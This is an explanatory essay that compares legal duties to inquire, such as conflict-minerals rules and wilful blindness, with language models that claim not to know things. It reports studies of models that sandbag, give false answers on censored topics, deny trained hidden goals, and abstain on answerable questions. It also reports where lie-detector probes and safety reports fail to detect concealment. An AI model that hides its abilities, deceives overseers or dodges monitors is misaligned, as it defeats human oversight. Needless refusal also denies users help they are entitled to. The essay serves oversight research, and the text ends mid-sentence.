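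Tracing has improved, but GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC. GAO compared the areas the rule was likely to affect most with other areas, using data from 2004 to 2022. Violence spread in the affected areas with small gold mines. In the average such area, the chance of a violent event in a given month was 43% to 95% higher than before the law passed.

The SEC disputed some of these findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results. GAO defined the affected areas partly as those where the Congolese president had banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011, so the estimate may include the effects of the ban as well as those of the US rule.

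Several researchers think that armed groups moved from the other three minerals to gold because it is easier to smuggle and harder to trace, and because much of it goes to jewelry markets that the rule doesn't cover. If so, the duty to inquire made some minerals less attractive to armed groups, but they moved to the one whose origin companies can most easily justify reporting as unknown.

In June 2026, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They cite an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, which comes to roughly half a million dollars for each company that filed in 2014. They also argue that the rule has contributed to US companies withdrawing from central Africa. A House committee had already approved a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives'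 *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), to repeal the disclosure requirement.

### Two stricter wordings

The US Environmental Protection Agency sets a stricter standard for chemical companies. According to EPA's *TSCA Chemical Data Reporting Revisions Under TSCA Section 8(a)* (2020), companies that make or import certain chemicals must report every four years on how they and others manufacture, process and use those chemicals. The regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires companies to report whatever is "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" them.

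The eCFR also defines that phrase to cover everything in the company's possession or control, plus whatever "a reasonable person similarly situated might be expected to possess, control, or know". Suppose a solvent maker reports that it doesn't know what its customers use the solvent for. If an old sales file shows that one of them makes paint stripper, the first half of the definition rules out the claim, even if no current manager has read the file. If there is no such file but similar companies routinely ask their customers, the second half rules it out.

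Before 2011, companies had to report processing and use only if the information was "readily obtainable", meaning known to the managers and supervisors responsible for the chemical. Companies did not have to search their files extensively, so the solvent maker could have left the file unread and truthfully claimed ignorance. The newer wording treats a company as knowing what is in its own records.

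Comparing a company with similar companies can let a whole industry stay ignorant. If no solvent maker asks its customers anything, a reasonable company in the same position might not be expected to know the answer. The standard survey of mineral suppliers may have a similar effect, because sending it has become normal whether or not the replies are any good. A regulator can avoid this by specifying a minimum search instead of relying on what companies usually do.

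In US federal civil lawsuits, one side can send the other a list of statements to admit or deny. Under Rule 36(a)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the recipient may answer that it doesn't know only if it states that it has made a reasonable inquiry and that "the information it knows or can readily obtain" is not enough to admit or deny the statement.

Suppose an investor suing the electronics maker asks it to admit that it bought tin from a particular smelter. If the company doesn't respond within 30 days, the court ordinarily treats the purchase as admitted. If the company replies that it doesn't know, without saying that it looked into the matter, the investor can ask the court to order a proper answer or treat the purchase as admitted. If the company doesn't admit the purchase and the investor later proves it, the company may have to pay the investor's costs of proving it.

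These consequences give the company a reason to search even when the answer will hurt it, which the conflict minerals rule mostly does not. A company might try to get around Rule 36 by reciting the required words without searching. In *Asea v. Southern Pacific* (1981), a federal appeals court held that a court may treat the statement as admitted if the party did not make a reasonable inquiry.

Rule 36 works partly because the opponent has a strong interest in challenging a weak answer and may already have documents that contradict it, whereas nobody has quite the same interest in challenging a filing about tin. The rule also requires less searching than the chemical standard in one respect, because it covers only information that a party knows or can readily obtain.

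### When avoiding knowledge counts as having it

A company breaks some laws only if it knew a certain fact. If it deliberately avoided learning that fact, a court can treat it as if it had known, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court set out the conditions in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011).

SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any US patents but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer found no problem, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to companies that resold them in the United States.

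To hold Pentalpha liable for encouraging others to infringe the patent, SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew the resale was infringing. The Supreme Court decided by eight votes to one that wilful blindness would do instead. It set two conditions:

- the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists;
- the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

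A careless company that should have seen the risk doesn't meet the first condition. The court also rejected a lower court's test, which required only that a company know of a risk and be deliberately indifferent to it. Pentalpha met both conditions. Its chief executive held US patents and knew that products made for sale abroad usually lacked US patent markings, and the fryer Pentalpha copied was bought in Hong Kong and had none. The court could see no reason for Pentalpha to hide the copying from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

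The first condition is hard to prove because it concerns what someone believed. If the electronics maker's buyers thought there was a 30% chance that their tin came from the DRC, the SEC's rule would require them to look further. The Supreme Court did not give a figure, but 30% would probably not count as a high probability.

The second condition is hard to prove because most avoidable ignorance comes from doing nothing. A company that never asks its smelter about the ore may just be lazy. The case is much stronger if the company used to record the origin of its ore and a manager stopped this after hearing about an armed group. An overseer therefore needs evidence of both the warning and the company's response, such as emails, changes in normal procedure, or instructions that left out an important fact.

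The doctrine may also discourage companies from starting to look. A company that asks a few questions may learn enough to believe that the bad news is probably true, and from then on it can be liable for looking away, so it runs less risk if it never asks. A duty of inquiry avoids this problem because it requires every company to start looking, whatever it already suspects.

### A search on record and a date for the answer

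The rules differ in the record they require, the effort they expect and how long they let a company's ignorance stand.

| | Record of the search | Standard of effort | Limit on "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conflict minerals rule, as adopted** | Public report on due diligence | Reasonable design, good faith and a recognized framework | Two years, or four for smaller companies |
| **Conflict minerals rule, under the 2017 relief** | Short public account of the first inquiry | Reasonable design and good faith | None |
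| **Chemical reporting** | No account of the search | What a similar reasonable company would know | None, but a new report every four years |
| **Rule 36(a)(4)** | Statement that the party inquired | Reasonable inquiry, using what it knows or can readily obtain | 30 days to answer, with a duty to correct the answer later |

A record helps only if somebody checks it. Congress told the Commerce Department to assess the accuracy of the conflict minerals audits, but in 2016 department officials told GAO that they lacked the expertise. The department later reviewed 19 audits from that year, then declined to recommend improvements while the SEC was reconsidering the rule. As of February 2026, the department had taken no further action.

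A standard of effort should consider what a search costs and what it is likely to find. Asking a smelter for a list of source countries costs little, so a company that hasn't asked has little excuse. Sending inspectors to remote mines in a war zone is expensive and dangerous, and a small company that buys a few grams of gold can reasonably rely on someone else's inspection.

A time limit is the hardest of the three to set, because there are some things a company can't find out however long it searches. If the electronics maker's gold passed through smugglers and a refinery in Dubai, two more years of searching may not help, and a strict deadline could push the company to stop buying from the region, including from honest miners. But without a deadline, the company can report the same search every year.

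A workable compromise could build on the SEC's original requirement that companies report improvements in their search. The electronics maker could keep reporting "unknown" after two years if it had tried something new, such as asking a different supplier or joining a tracing scheme. It would lose that option if another customer of the same smelter had already traced its tin.

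## When a model says it does not know but does

An investor who suspects that the electronics maker knows where its tin came from can ask a court for the company's emails. But a language model's knowledge is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read like a document, so a developer has to test the model or try to interpret what happens inside it.

A model may say it does not know something it knows for any of three reasons. Training may have made it a habit to say "I don't know" in certain situations, regardless of what it knows. Its developer may have trained it to withhold information on some subject. Or it may hide what it knows because revealing it would interfere with a goal. The reply can be identical in each case, but the remedies differ. Better training examples can correct a habit, but a model that hides knowledge to serve a goal has just as much reason to deceive evaluators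 in the next test.

### An extra option on a true-or-false test

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave 1,000 logic problems to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Half of the problems came from FLD, a set of artificial logic puzzles, and half from FOLIO, whose problems use more natural language. Each problem listed some facts and a conclusion, which the model had to mark true or false. They then repeated the test with a third option, "Unknown", although the facts were always enough to decide whether the conclusion was true or false. The table gives each model's accuracy without and with the extra option, and how often it chose "Unknown".

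| | FLD accuracy | FLD "Unknown" | FOLIO accuracy | FOLIO "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 78.4% → 53.0% | 42.4% | 87.0% → 75.4% | 19.4% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 61.9% → 23.2% | 69.4% | 84.2% → 72.0% | 22.2% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 76.5% → 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.0% → 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation. They removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems on which a model had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate run, they asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because nobody could. The models replied that the problem was unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

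The extra option had almost the same effect when it was an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". One model wrote that it would choose "'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". When the researchers repeated the test three times on problems where a model had abstained, it abstained all three times on 66% of them, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

Ling and colleagues conclude that models may imitate the surface pattern of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. The results only partly support this. If a model that got 66% of true-or-false questions right either knew the answer or guessed, it knew only about 32% of the answers and guessed half of the rest correctly. If it was about 66% sure of every answer, abstaining would be right whenever the error penalty is above about 2. The option to abstain also reduced wrong answers from about 21 per hundred problems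 to 6. It reduced right answers by 20, but that trade is worthwhile if the penalty is above roughly 1.4.

In logic, "unknown" also means that the facts don't settle the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof might conclude that none exists. That would be a mistake about the problem, not a false claim about its own knowledge, and it would explain why the models attributed their abstentions to the problem. It also fits the finding that they abstained more as proofs got longer. But abstention rates could exceed 20% even on problems that needed only one to three steps, so long proofs can't be the whole explanation.

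An "Unknown" option made little difference on four sets of multiple-choice questions, including medical exams, where the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time. The lettered format doesn't seem to explain this, because adding lettered options to the logic problems left the effect there largely unchanged.

Models can abstain far more often on other multiple-choice questions. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 questions based on Arctic research, with an option to abstain. When the choices included the right answer, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the three Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, so the rate depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer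 was available.

On questions that had a right answer available, the published figures imply that Astra was right about 92% of the time when it answered. It seems to have answered only when its confidence was very high. Counting the ones it declined, it got about 34% of these questions right, while the earlier ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which answered almost everything, got about 57%. Astra could probably have answered many of the questions it declined, but this is a guess because Wilcox and colleagues didn't ask them again without the option to decline. No Arctic expert checked the questions.

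Part of the evidence that this is a trained habit comes from comparing versions of the same model. Ling and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 and Gemma 4, for a total of 15 models. In Olmo, the extra option had the largest effect on the version trained on examples of good replies. Among the smaller Gemma models, the versions trained to follow instructions abstained more than the untrained ones, but this gap largely closed in the biggest models. They suggest that training examples can't teach a model to tell an unanswerable question from one that is merely too hard if the answer to both is "I don't know".

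A more direct experiment made a model abstain without changing the question. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that is associated with abstaining. When the researchers strengthened this pattern in Llama 3.1, the model abstained on 98% of answerable questions, versus 9% with a random pattern. Qwen 3.5, given the same treatment, both abstained and attempted an answer in most of its replies.

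There is therefore strong evidence that training and wording can make a model say it does not know an answer it could have given. It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Training a model to keep quiet

The best evidence of trained withholding comes from downloadable models from Chinese developers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked these models 90 questions about 12 censored topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. They compared the replies with more than 1,500 facts taken from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and checked by another model.

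| | Refused | Stated something false | Facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B** | 6% | 37% | 45% |
| **Qwen3-VL-8B** | 18% | 45% | 14% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 16% | 38% | 15% |
| **MiniMax-M2.5** | 20% | 44% | 25% |
| **Qwen3.5-397B** | 19% | 44% | 25% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 0% | 4% | 82% |

All five censored models made false statements at least twice as often as they refused. Some replies denied or contradicted well-documented events, and others changed the subject. An overseer who looked only for "I don't know" would therefore miss most of the withholding. The rates are higher than a typical user would see because the researchers started with 960 questions and kept those on which Qwen3-32B did worst.

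The models had much of the missing information. They sometimes gave it unprompted, and the researchers recovered more by changing the prompts or by training the models to be honest about unrelated subjects. Over ten attempts at each question, Qwen3-VL-8B gave 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after it. For DeepSeek-R1, better prompting raised the share from 26% to about 90%. None of these methods taught the models the censored facts, and none eliminated the false statements.

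This is stronger evidence than the logic tests, because the models produced the facts they had left out. But the false statements may not all have been lies, since a model may have learned both the official version and the suppressed one from its training data.

Developers may also train a model to deny having knowledge that they want removed. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists stock replies for this purpose, including "I haven't learned about that topic" and "That hasn't been included in my training data." If the training leaves the knowledge in place, the developer has taught the model to claim ignorance falsely. Even if the knowledge is gone, the reply about training data is untrue. The paper proposes polite refusals as an alternative. A model that replied "I can't discuss that" would protect the same information without misleading anyone about what it knows.

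### Concealing ability to gain something

Models can deliberately perform below their ability when showing it would have bad consequences. This is called sandbagging, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusing for safety reasons. It is much harder to say whether models sandbag without researchers inducing it.

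*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, is not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. In one sandbagging study the paper describes, the prompt told the model to give wrong answers whenever a right one might reveal dangerous information. The model obeyed, which showed that it could underperform, but not that it tended to do so unasked.

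They compare this work with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. A prompt that states the desired behavior is a much more obvious cue than theirs.

Their criticism is less decisive against studies that give a model a motive to fail but don't tell it to. In the test that OpenAI later adapted for confessions, a high score would keep the model from being deployed. Some models did worse as a result and wrote in their reasoning that they needed to. A skeptic can reply that the researchers had given the model both a goal and an obvious threat to that goal. There is therefore good evidence that models can conceal an ability when a test gives them a reason to, but only weak evidence on how often they find such a reason themselves.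 With most everyday questions, a model has nothing to gain from concealment that would outweigh the risk of getting caught.

### Asking again

The simplest check is to ask the question again without the option to abstain. If habit was the only obstacle, the model should now give the answer. Ling and colleagues got their 66% this way.

Lucky guesses are the main source of error. On 100 true-or-false questions, a model with no knowledge would get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A score of 66 is more than three standard deviations higher, so the model almost certainly knew something. But a guess on any one question has an even chance of being right, so the test can't identify which claims of ignorance were false. Open questions are better because lucky guesses are rare. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, only about one in ten of its additional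 answers were right.

An honest model can also give the right answer on its second attempt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95% to 98% of the facts in its test but fail to recall 26% to 34% when they answer directly and 11% to 12% when they reason first. A model that says "I don't know" and then reaches the answer by reasoning is like a person trying to remember a name. A little more effort would have avoided the ignorance, but the first reply wasn't a lie.

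Asking again does least against strategic concealment, because the model can simply give a wrong answer.

### Scoring worse than chance

Psychologists have a test for people who fake memory loss or a sensory problem. As Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, the examinee repeatedly chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. Someone with a real impairment guesses and gets about half right. Someone who is faking may recognize the right answers and avoid them, and so score well below half. On 100 questions, a person who was guessing would get 35 or fewer right less than once in 500 tests.

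The test rarely flags an honest person but misses many who are faking. Orthey and colleagues note that a substantial share of fakers deliberately answer at random, which produces the same score as real ignorance. Clinicians therefore often use a higher cut-off that even most impaired people can meet. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, a standard memory test with such a cut-off identified 16 of 20 people instructed to fake, with no false alarms. The honest group was about as small, though, so a false-alarm rate of 10% could easily have gone unnoticed. Scores below the cut-off but far above chance are also ambiguous for people with brain injuries, according to the review *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*.

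Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the test on three small language models. The questions had ten options, so a guesser would get 10% right. Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately and gave them 500 questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 scores, one per model in each subject, was significantly below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%. The test produced no false alarms when the models answered normally.

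When told to do badly, two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly gave the same answers as before. Llama-3-8B did worse, but largely because it favored options E and F regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that an unusual spread of answer positions might reveal deliberate underperformance even when accuracy doesn't.

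When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the least likely answer, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3%. Both models could recognize right answers well enough to avoid them, but they hadn't done so when told to underperform. A more capable model might do so, and the test would then work. The pilot shows only that a score at or above chance is not a sign of ignorance.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

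*Inside-Out* (2025) describes a way to look for knowledge that a model never expresses. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a proposed answer was right. On 56% of the questions, the model gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers added the right answer to the list of candidates themselves. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked this added answer above every wrong one.

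A developer who found such a signal when a model said "I don't know" would have reason to believe the model held the answer in some form. But calling that statement false would be harsh if the model couldn't have produced the answer in 1,000 tries. The method also needs someone to supply the right answer, so it can't reveal a secret the overseer doesn't already know.

The signal may not even indicate whether an answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned. If a model strongly associates a chemist with a university where the chemist never worked, recalling that mistake can look almost the same internally as recalling a fact. A developer could then wrongly conclude that the model had withheld a correct answer, when it had only learned an error and was right to abstain.

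A developer can use a model's internal activity to predict that it is about to decline, but can't be sure from that activity whether the model lacks the answer or is unwilling to give it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* compares the internal patterns for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The three patterns overlap, and strengthening one of them also made the model abstain more in the other two situations.

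### Lie detectors and false alarms

A lie detector for a language model estimates whether the model believes what it has just said. Some detectors are probes, small programs trained to use the model's activations to tell honest statements from false ones. Others use a second model to read the first model's written reasoning, or compare the answers it gives to follow-up questions.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors. To produce lies to detect, they trained 13 models to behave in a certain way and deny it. One of these models had learned to believe that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. But when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender, although it had written in its reasoning that it knew.

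The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements correctly identified, so random guessing would score 50%. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, two probes and a detector based on unrelated follow-up questions scored between 81% and 85%. On the models trained to lie, one probe fell from 85% to 52%, the other from 81% to 65%, and the follow-up questions from 85% to 50%. A model that read the reasoning still scored 82%, but this score is inflated because the researchers had kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

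Results improved within months. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 conversations and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random lie higher than a random honest statement, was between 90% and 99.7% for five of the models. It was 81% and 83% for the two models that denied knowing the user's gender, and 63% for one that hid its ability at math. The probes therefore did worst on the three models whose behavior is closest to a false "I don't know", where this check would matter most.

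Hollinsworth and colleagues think the math model may not have believed it was underperforming when they asked. After they showed it an example of its own behavior, the figure rose to 93%. They also found that a much simpler method did about as well overall. This method compared how likely the model was to answer yes and no when asked whether it had responded truthfully.

Sometimes asking the model to check its own work is enough. Casademunt and colleagues had the two smaller Qwen models judge their own replies about censored topics. The table gives the share of untruthful replies that each method flagged, then the share of truthful replies it flagged by mistake.

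| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model judges the reply as if another model wrote it** | 80.9% / 8.3% | 95.5% / 29.0% |
| **Model answers a question about its own reply** | 77.6% / 27.0% | 20.5% / 51.6% |
| **Probe** | 85.7% / 43.0% | 68.7% / 3.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B was good at spotting false replies when they weren't identified as its own. But when asked about its own replies, it admitted to inaccuracy more often after truthful ones than after false ones. A developer couldn't use these admissions without training the model further.

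A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when the overseer limits false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 57% of the cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when they allowed 1%.

False alarms matter more when real deception is rare. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims of ignorance and 100 of them are false. A detector that catches 94% of the false claims and flags 2% of the honest ones would flag 94 false claims and 198 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong. If the developer penalized every flagged claim in training, most of the penalties would fall on honest admissions.

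Some lie detectors may be detecting something other than lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, and many seemed to track whether the model was following instructions or how likely its wording was. If a developer has told a model to say "I don't know" when unsure, such a probe might classify a false "I don't know" as honest because the model was following instructions.

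### Why passing every check does not prove ignorance

These checks look for evidence that a model knows something, such as a right answer, a score far below chance or a reliable internal signal. If they find none, either the model lacks the knowledge or the checks missed it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the models they tested to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. When the model was talking to a business customer, a probe caught 94% of its false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When it was talking to a free user, the same kind of probe caught only 2% of its false denials. The model behaves normally with free users, and the researchers suggest that it may not "believe" it has the hidden goal then. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user could easily have missed that goal.

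Passing a check is still some evidence that a model is not concealing an answer. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance of concealment, and the check catches 60% of concealment and wrongly flags 2% of honest claims. If the model passes, the chance of concealment falls to about 9%. Passing a second check with the same error rates would lower it to 4%, but only if the two checks' errors are independent. They are unlikely to be, since a model that answers at random can defeat both a repeated question and a forced choice.

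The 60% in this example would also be hard to establish. To measure how many lies a detector catches, researchers need lies they are sure of, which requires some other way to tell what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this limits researchers to models whose lies show up somewhere, such as in the written reasoning. A model that concealed its knowledge more thoroughly would be left out of the test. Cooney and colleagues judge that current detectors are far from supporting a claim such as 95% confidence that a model doesn't have a particular goal.

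An overseer can be more certain by choosing questions that the model could not possibly answer, because "I don't know" is then true whatever is going on inside the model. OpenAI did this by removing the image a question was about, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* did it by asking who wrote novels that don't exist. But this only works for facts that an overseer can invent or take away. A developer who wants to know whether a model lacks a dangerous ability can't remove that ability first, and can only report which attempts to bring it out have failed.

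## What AI developers' safety reports do with "we cannot rule it out"

Suppose a developer has tried and failed to bring out a new model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, but still can't tell whether the model has that ability. It writes in its safety report that it cannot rule the danger out. The effect of that statement depends on the developer's default, meaning what it does while the question is open. Under a cautious default, it treats the danger as present and adds safeguards, while under a permissive default, it treats the danger as absent until somebody demonstrates it. Drug regulators generally use a cautious default and criminal courts a permissive one.

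### What each default rewards

Suppose the safeguards cost the developer 10 units and a test for the danger costs 1. The table gives the developer's total cost in each case.

| | Unresolved danger counts as present | Unresolved danger counts as absent |
|---|---|---|
| **No test** | 10 | 0 |
| **Test clears the model** | 1 | 1 |
| **Test finds the danger** | 11 | 11 |
| **Test settles nothing** | 11 | 1 |

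Suppose the test has a 30% chance of clearing the model, a 20% chance of finding the danger and a 50% chance of settling nothing. Under the cautious default, testing costs 8 units on average and not testing costs 10, so the developer tests. Under the permissive default, testing costs 3 units on average and not testing costs nothing, so a developer that considers only its own costs will leave the model untested. If it has to test, it will prefer a weak test that is unlikely to find anything.

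The cautious default can also discourage testing. With these costs, the test is worth running only if it has more than a 10% chance of clearing the model. That chance falls as models become more capable, and at some point the developer does better to install the safeguards and skip the test. The safeguards still protect users, but nobody learns how dangerous the model is or whether it needs stronger safeguards than it has.

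Each default also gives developers a reason to misreport. Under the cautious default, a developer whose test was inconclusive saves 10 units if it can pass the result off as a clearance, perhaps by writing "we found no evidence of the ability" and leaving out how weak the test was. Under the permissive default, a developer that has found the danger saves 10 units by reporting that its results are unclear. An overseer should therefore look for overstated reassurance under the cautious default and false claims of ignorance under the permissive one.

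For a severe danger, the cautious default is usually the better choice. If there is a 2% chance that the danger is real, and releasing the model without safeguards would then cause 10,000 units of harm to other people, the expected harm is 200 units, compared with a burden of 10 units from the safeguards. But no developer can rule out every imaginable danger, so a cautious default needs a list of dangers or some reason for suspicion to trigger it, as the SEC's "reason to believe" does for minerals.

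### Safeguards without proof of danger

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly capable models, listed capability thresholds that required stronger protection. Anthropic had to apply that protection if a model reached a threshold. As a precaution, it also had to do so if it had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

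Claude Opus 4 met the second condition because Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the stronger standard, called AI Safety Level 3, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for that standard with every earlier model, but it wanted to study Opus 4 in more detail before deciding. It did rule out the need for the next level up.

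The decision was easier because the safeguards were nearly ready. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on them while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them. A developer that starts work on safeguards only after an unclear test result has to choose between delaying the release and finding a way to call the result clear.

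The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic runs some in real time to block concerning uses and more powerful ones afterwards to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. It exempts some users from the blocking. Classifiers take computing power, and they will sometimes block a harmless question from a biology student.

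Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since listed the biological safeguards among measures that were "very costly to us commercially", in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also gives better evidence for them than Anthropic had in May 2025, including potential misuse attempts that the company blocked and worrying results from trials of how much the models help people with biology. The precaution looks justified in hindsight, although a single case can't show how often such precautions are wasted.

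OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which brings extra safeguards. The threshold is whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met it. One employee argued that releasing it without those safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The safeguards included refusing prompts that might be meant to help make a bioweapon and flagging risky requests for expert review. A few weeks later, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way for the same reason.

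Anthropic's own policy required safeguards because the company lacked proof that its model was safe enough. OpenAI had no proof that its model was dangerous, and described its safeguards as a precaution it had "chosen" to take. The resulting protection was much the same, but outsiders can hold a company to a written rule more easily than to a choice, which the company may make differently next time.

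*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's decision as an example for the industry. The post *ChatGPT Agent* is more critical, pointing out that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim by OpenAI that its "High" security controls were in place. It adds that OpenAI did not appear to measure "autonomy", which seemed to be the main ability relevant to the company's safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. If so, OpenAI's openness about biology gave readers no information about a danger that could matter as much.

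Neither company's admission forced it to cancel a launch. Safeguards against misuse let a developer sell a model before the question is settled. If no adequate safeguard exists, a cautious default means holding the model back. That costs far more than 10 units, so the developer is much more tempted to word its doubt as reassurance.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, charges that the third version of its policy abandons commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei's defense, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, is that the company needs the flexibility. Flexibility helps when a rule written years earlier fits a new model badly. But it also leaves the company to decide what consequences its own uncertainty should have, so readers depend more on the quality of its argument and on whoever checks it.

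### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic now makes that argument in long public risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to mid-July. For misalignment in high-stakes settings, the company raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

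Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they credited this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving the examples out made the company look better, and readers of the public report couldn't have known that.

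An argument from limited capabilities depends on how well those capabilities were tested. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the August report covers, before the model's release in June. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks, a small set meant to give a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit. It would have needed more hard tasks to do so from testing alone.

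METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier AI research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend across earlier models, a little information from Anthropic, and Mythos 5's mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and focusing on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a best guess, but it is weaker than a clear failure on a test would have been.

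METR (2026) had drawn a similar distinction in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about models automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

A financial auditor with too little evidence could not approve the accounts on a best guess. METR gives readers more information by reporting both its best guess about the risk and its view of the company's argument, but this approach is also easier to misuse. A company can truthfully announce that an outside reviewer agreed the risk was low, and leave out that the reviewer thought the company hadn't shown that it was.

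### No evidence, no test and no chance of detection

A safety report can omit a danger because a good test found nothing, because nobody ran a test, or because the test could not have found it. "We found no evidence" is literally true in all three cases.

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden dangerous tendency, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch the tendency with probability d, the chance that it is there after the test finds nothing is

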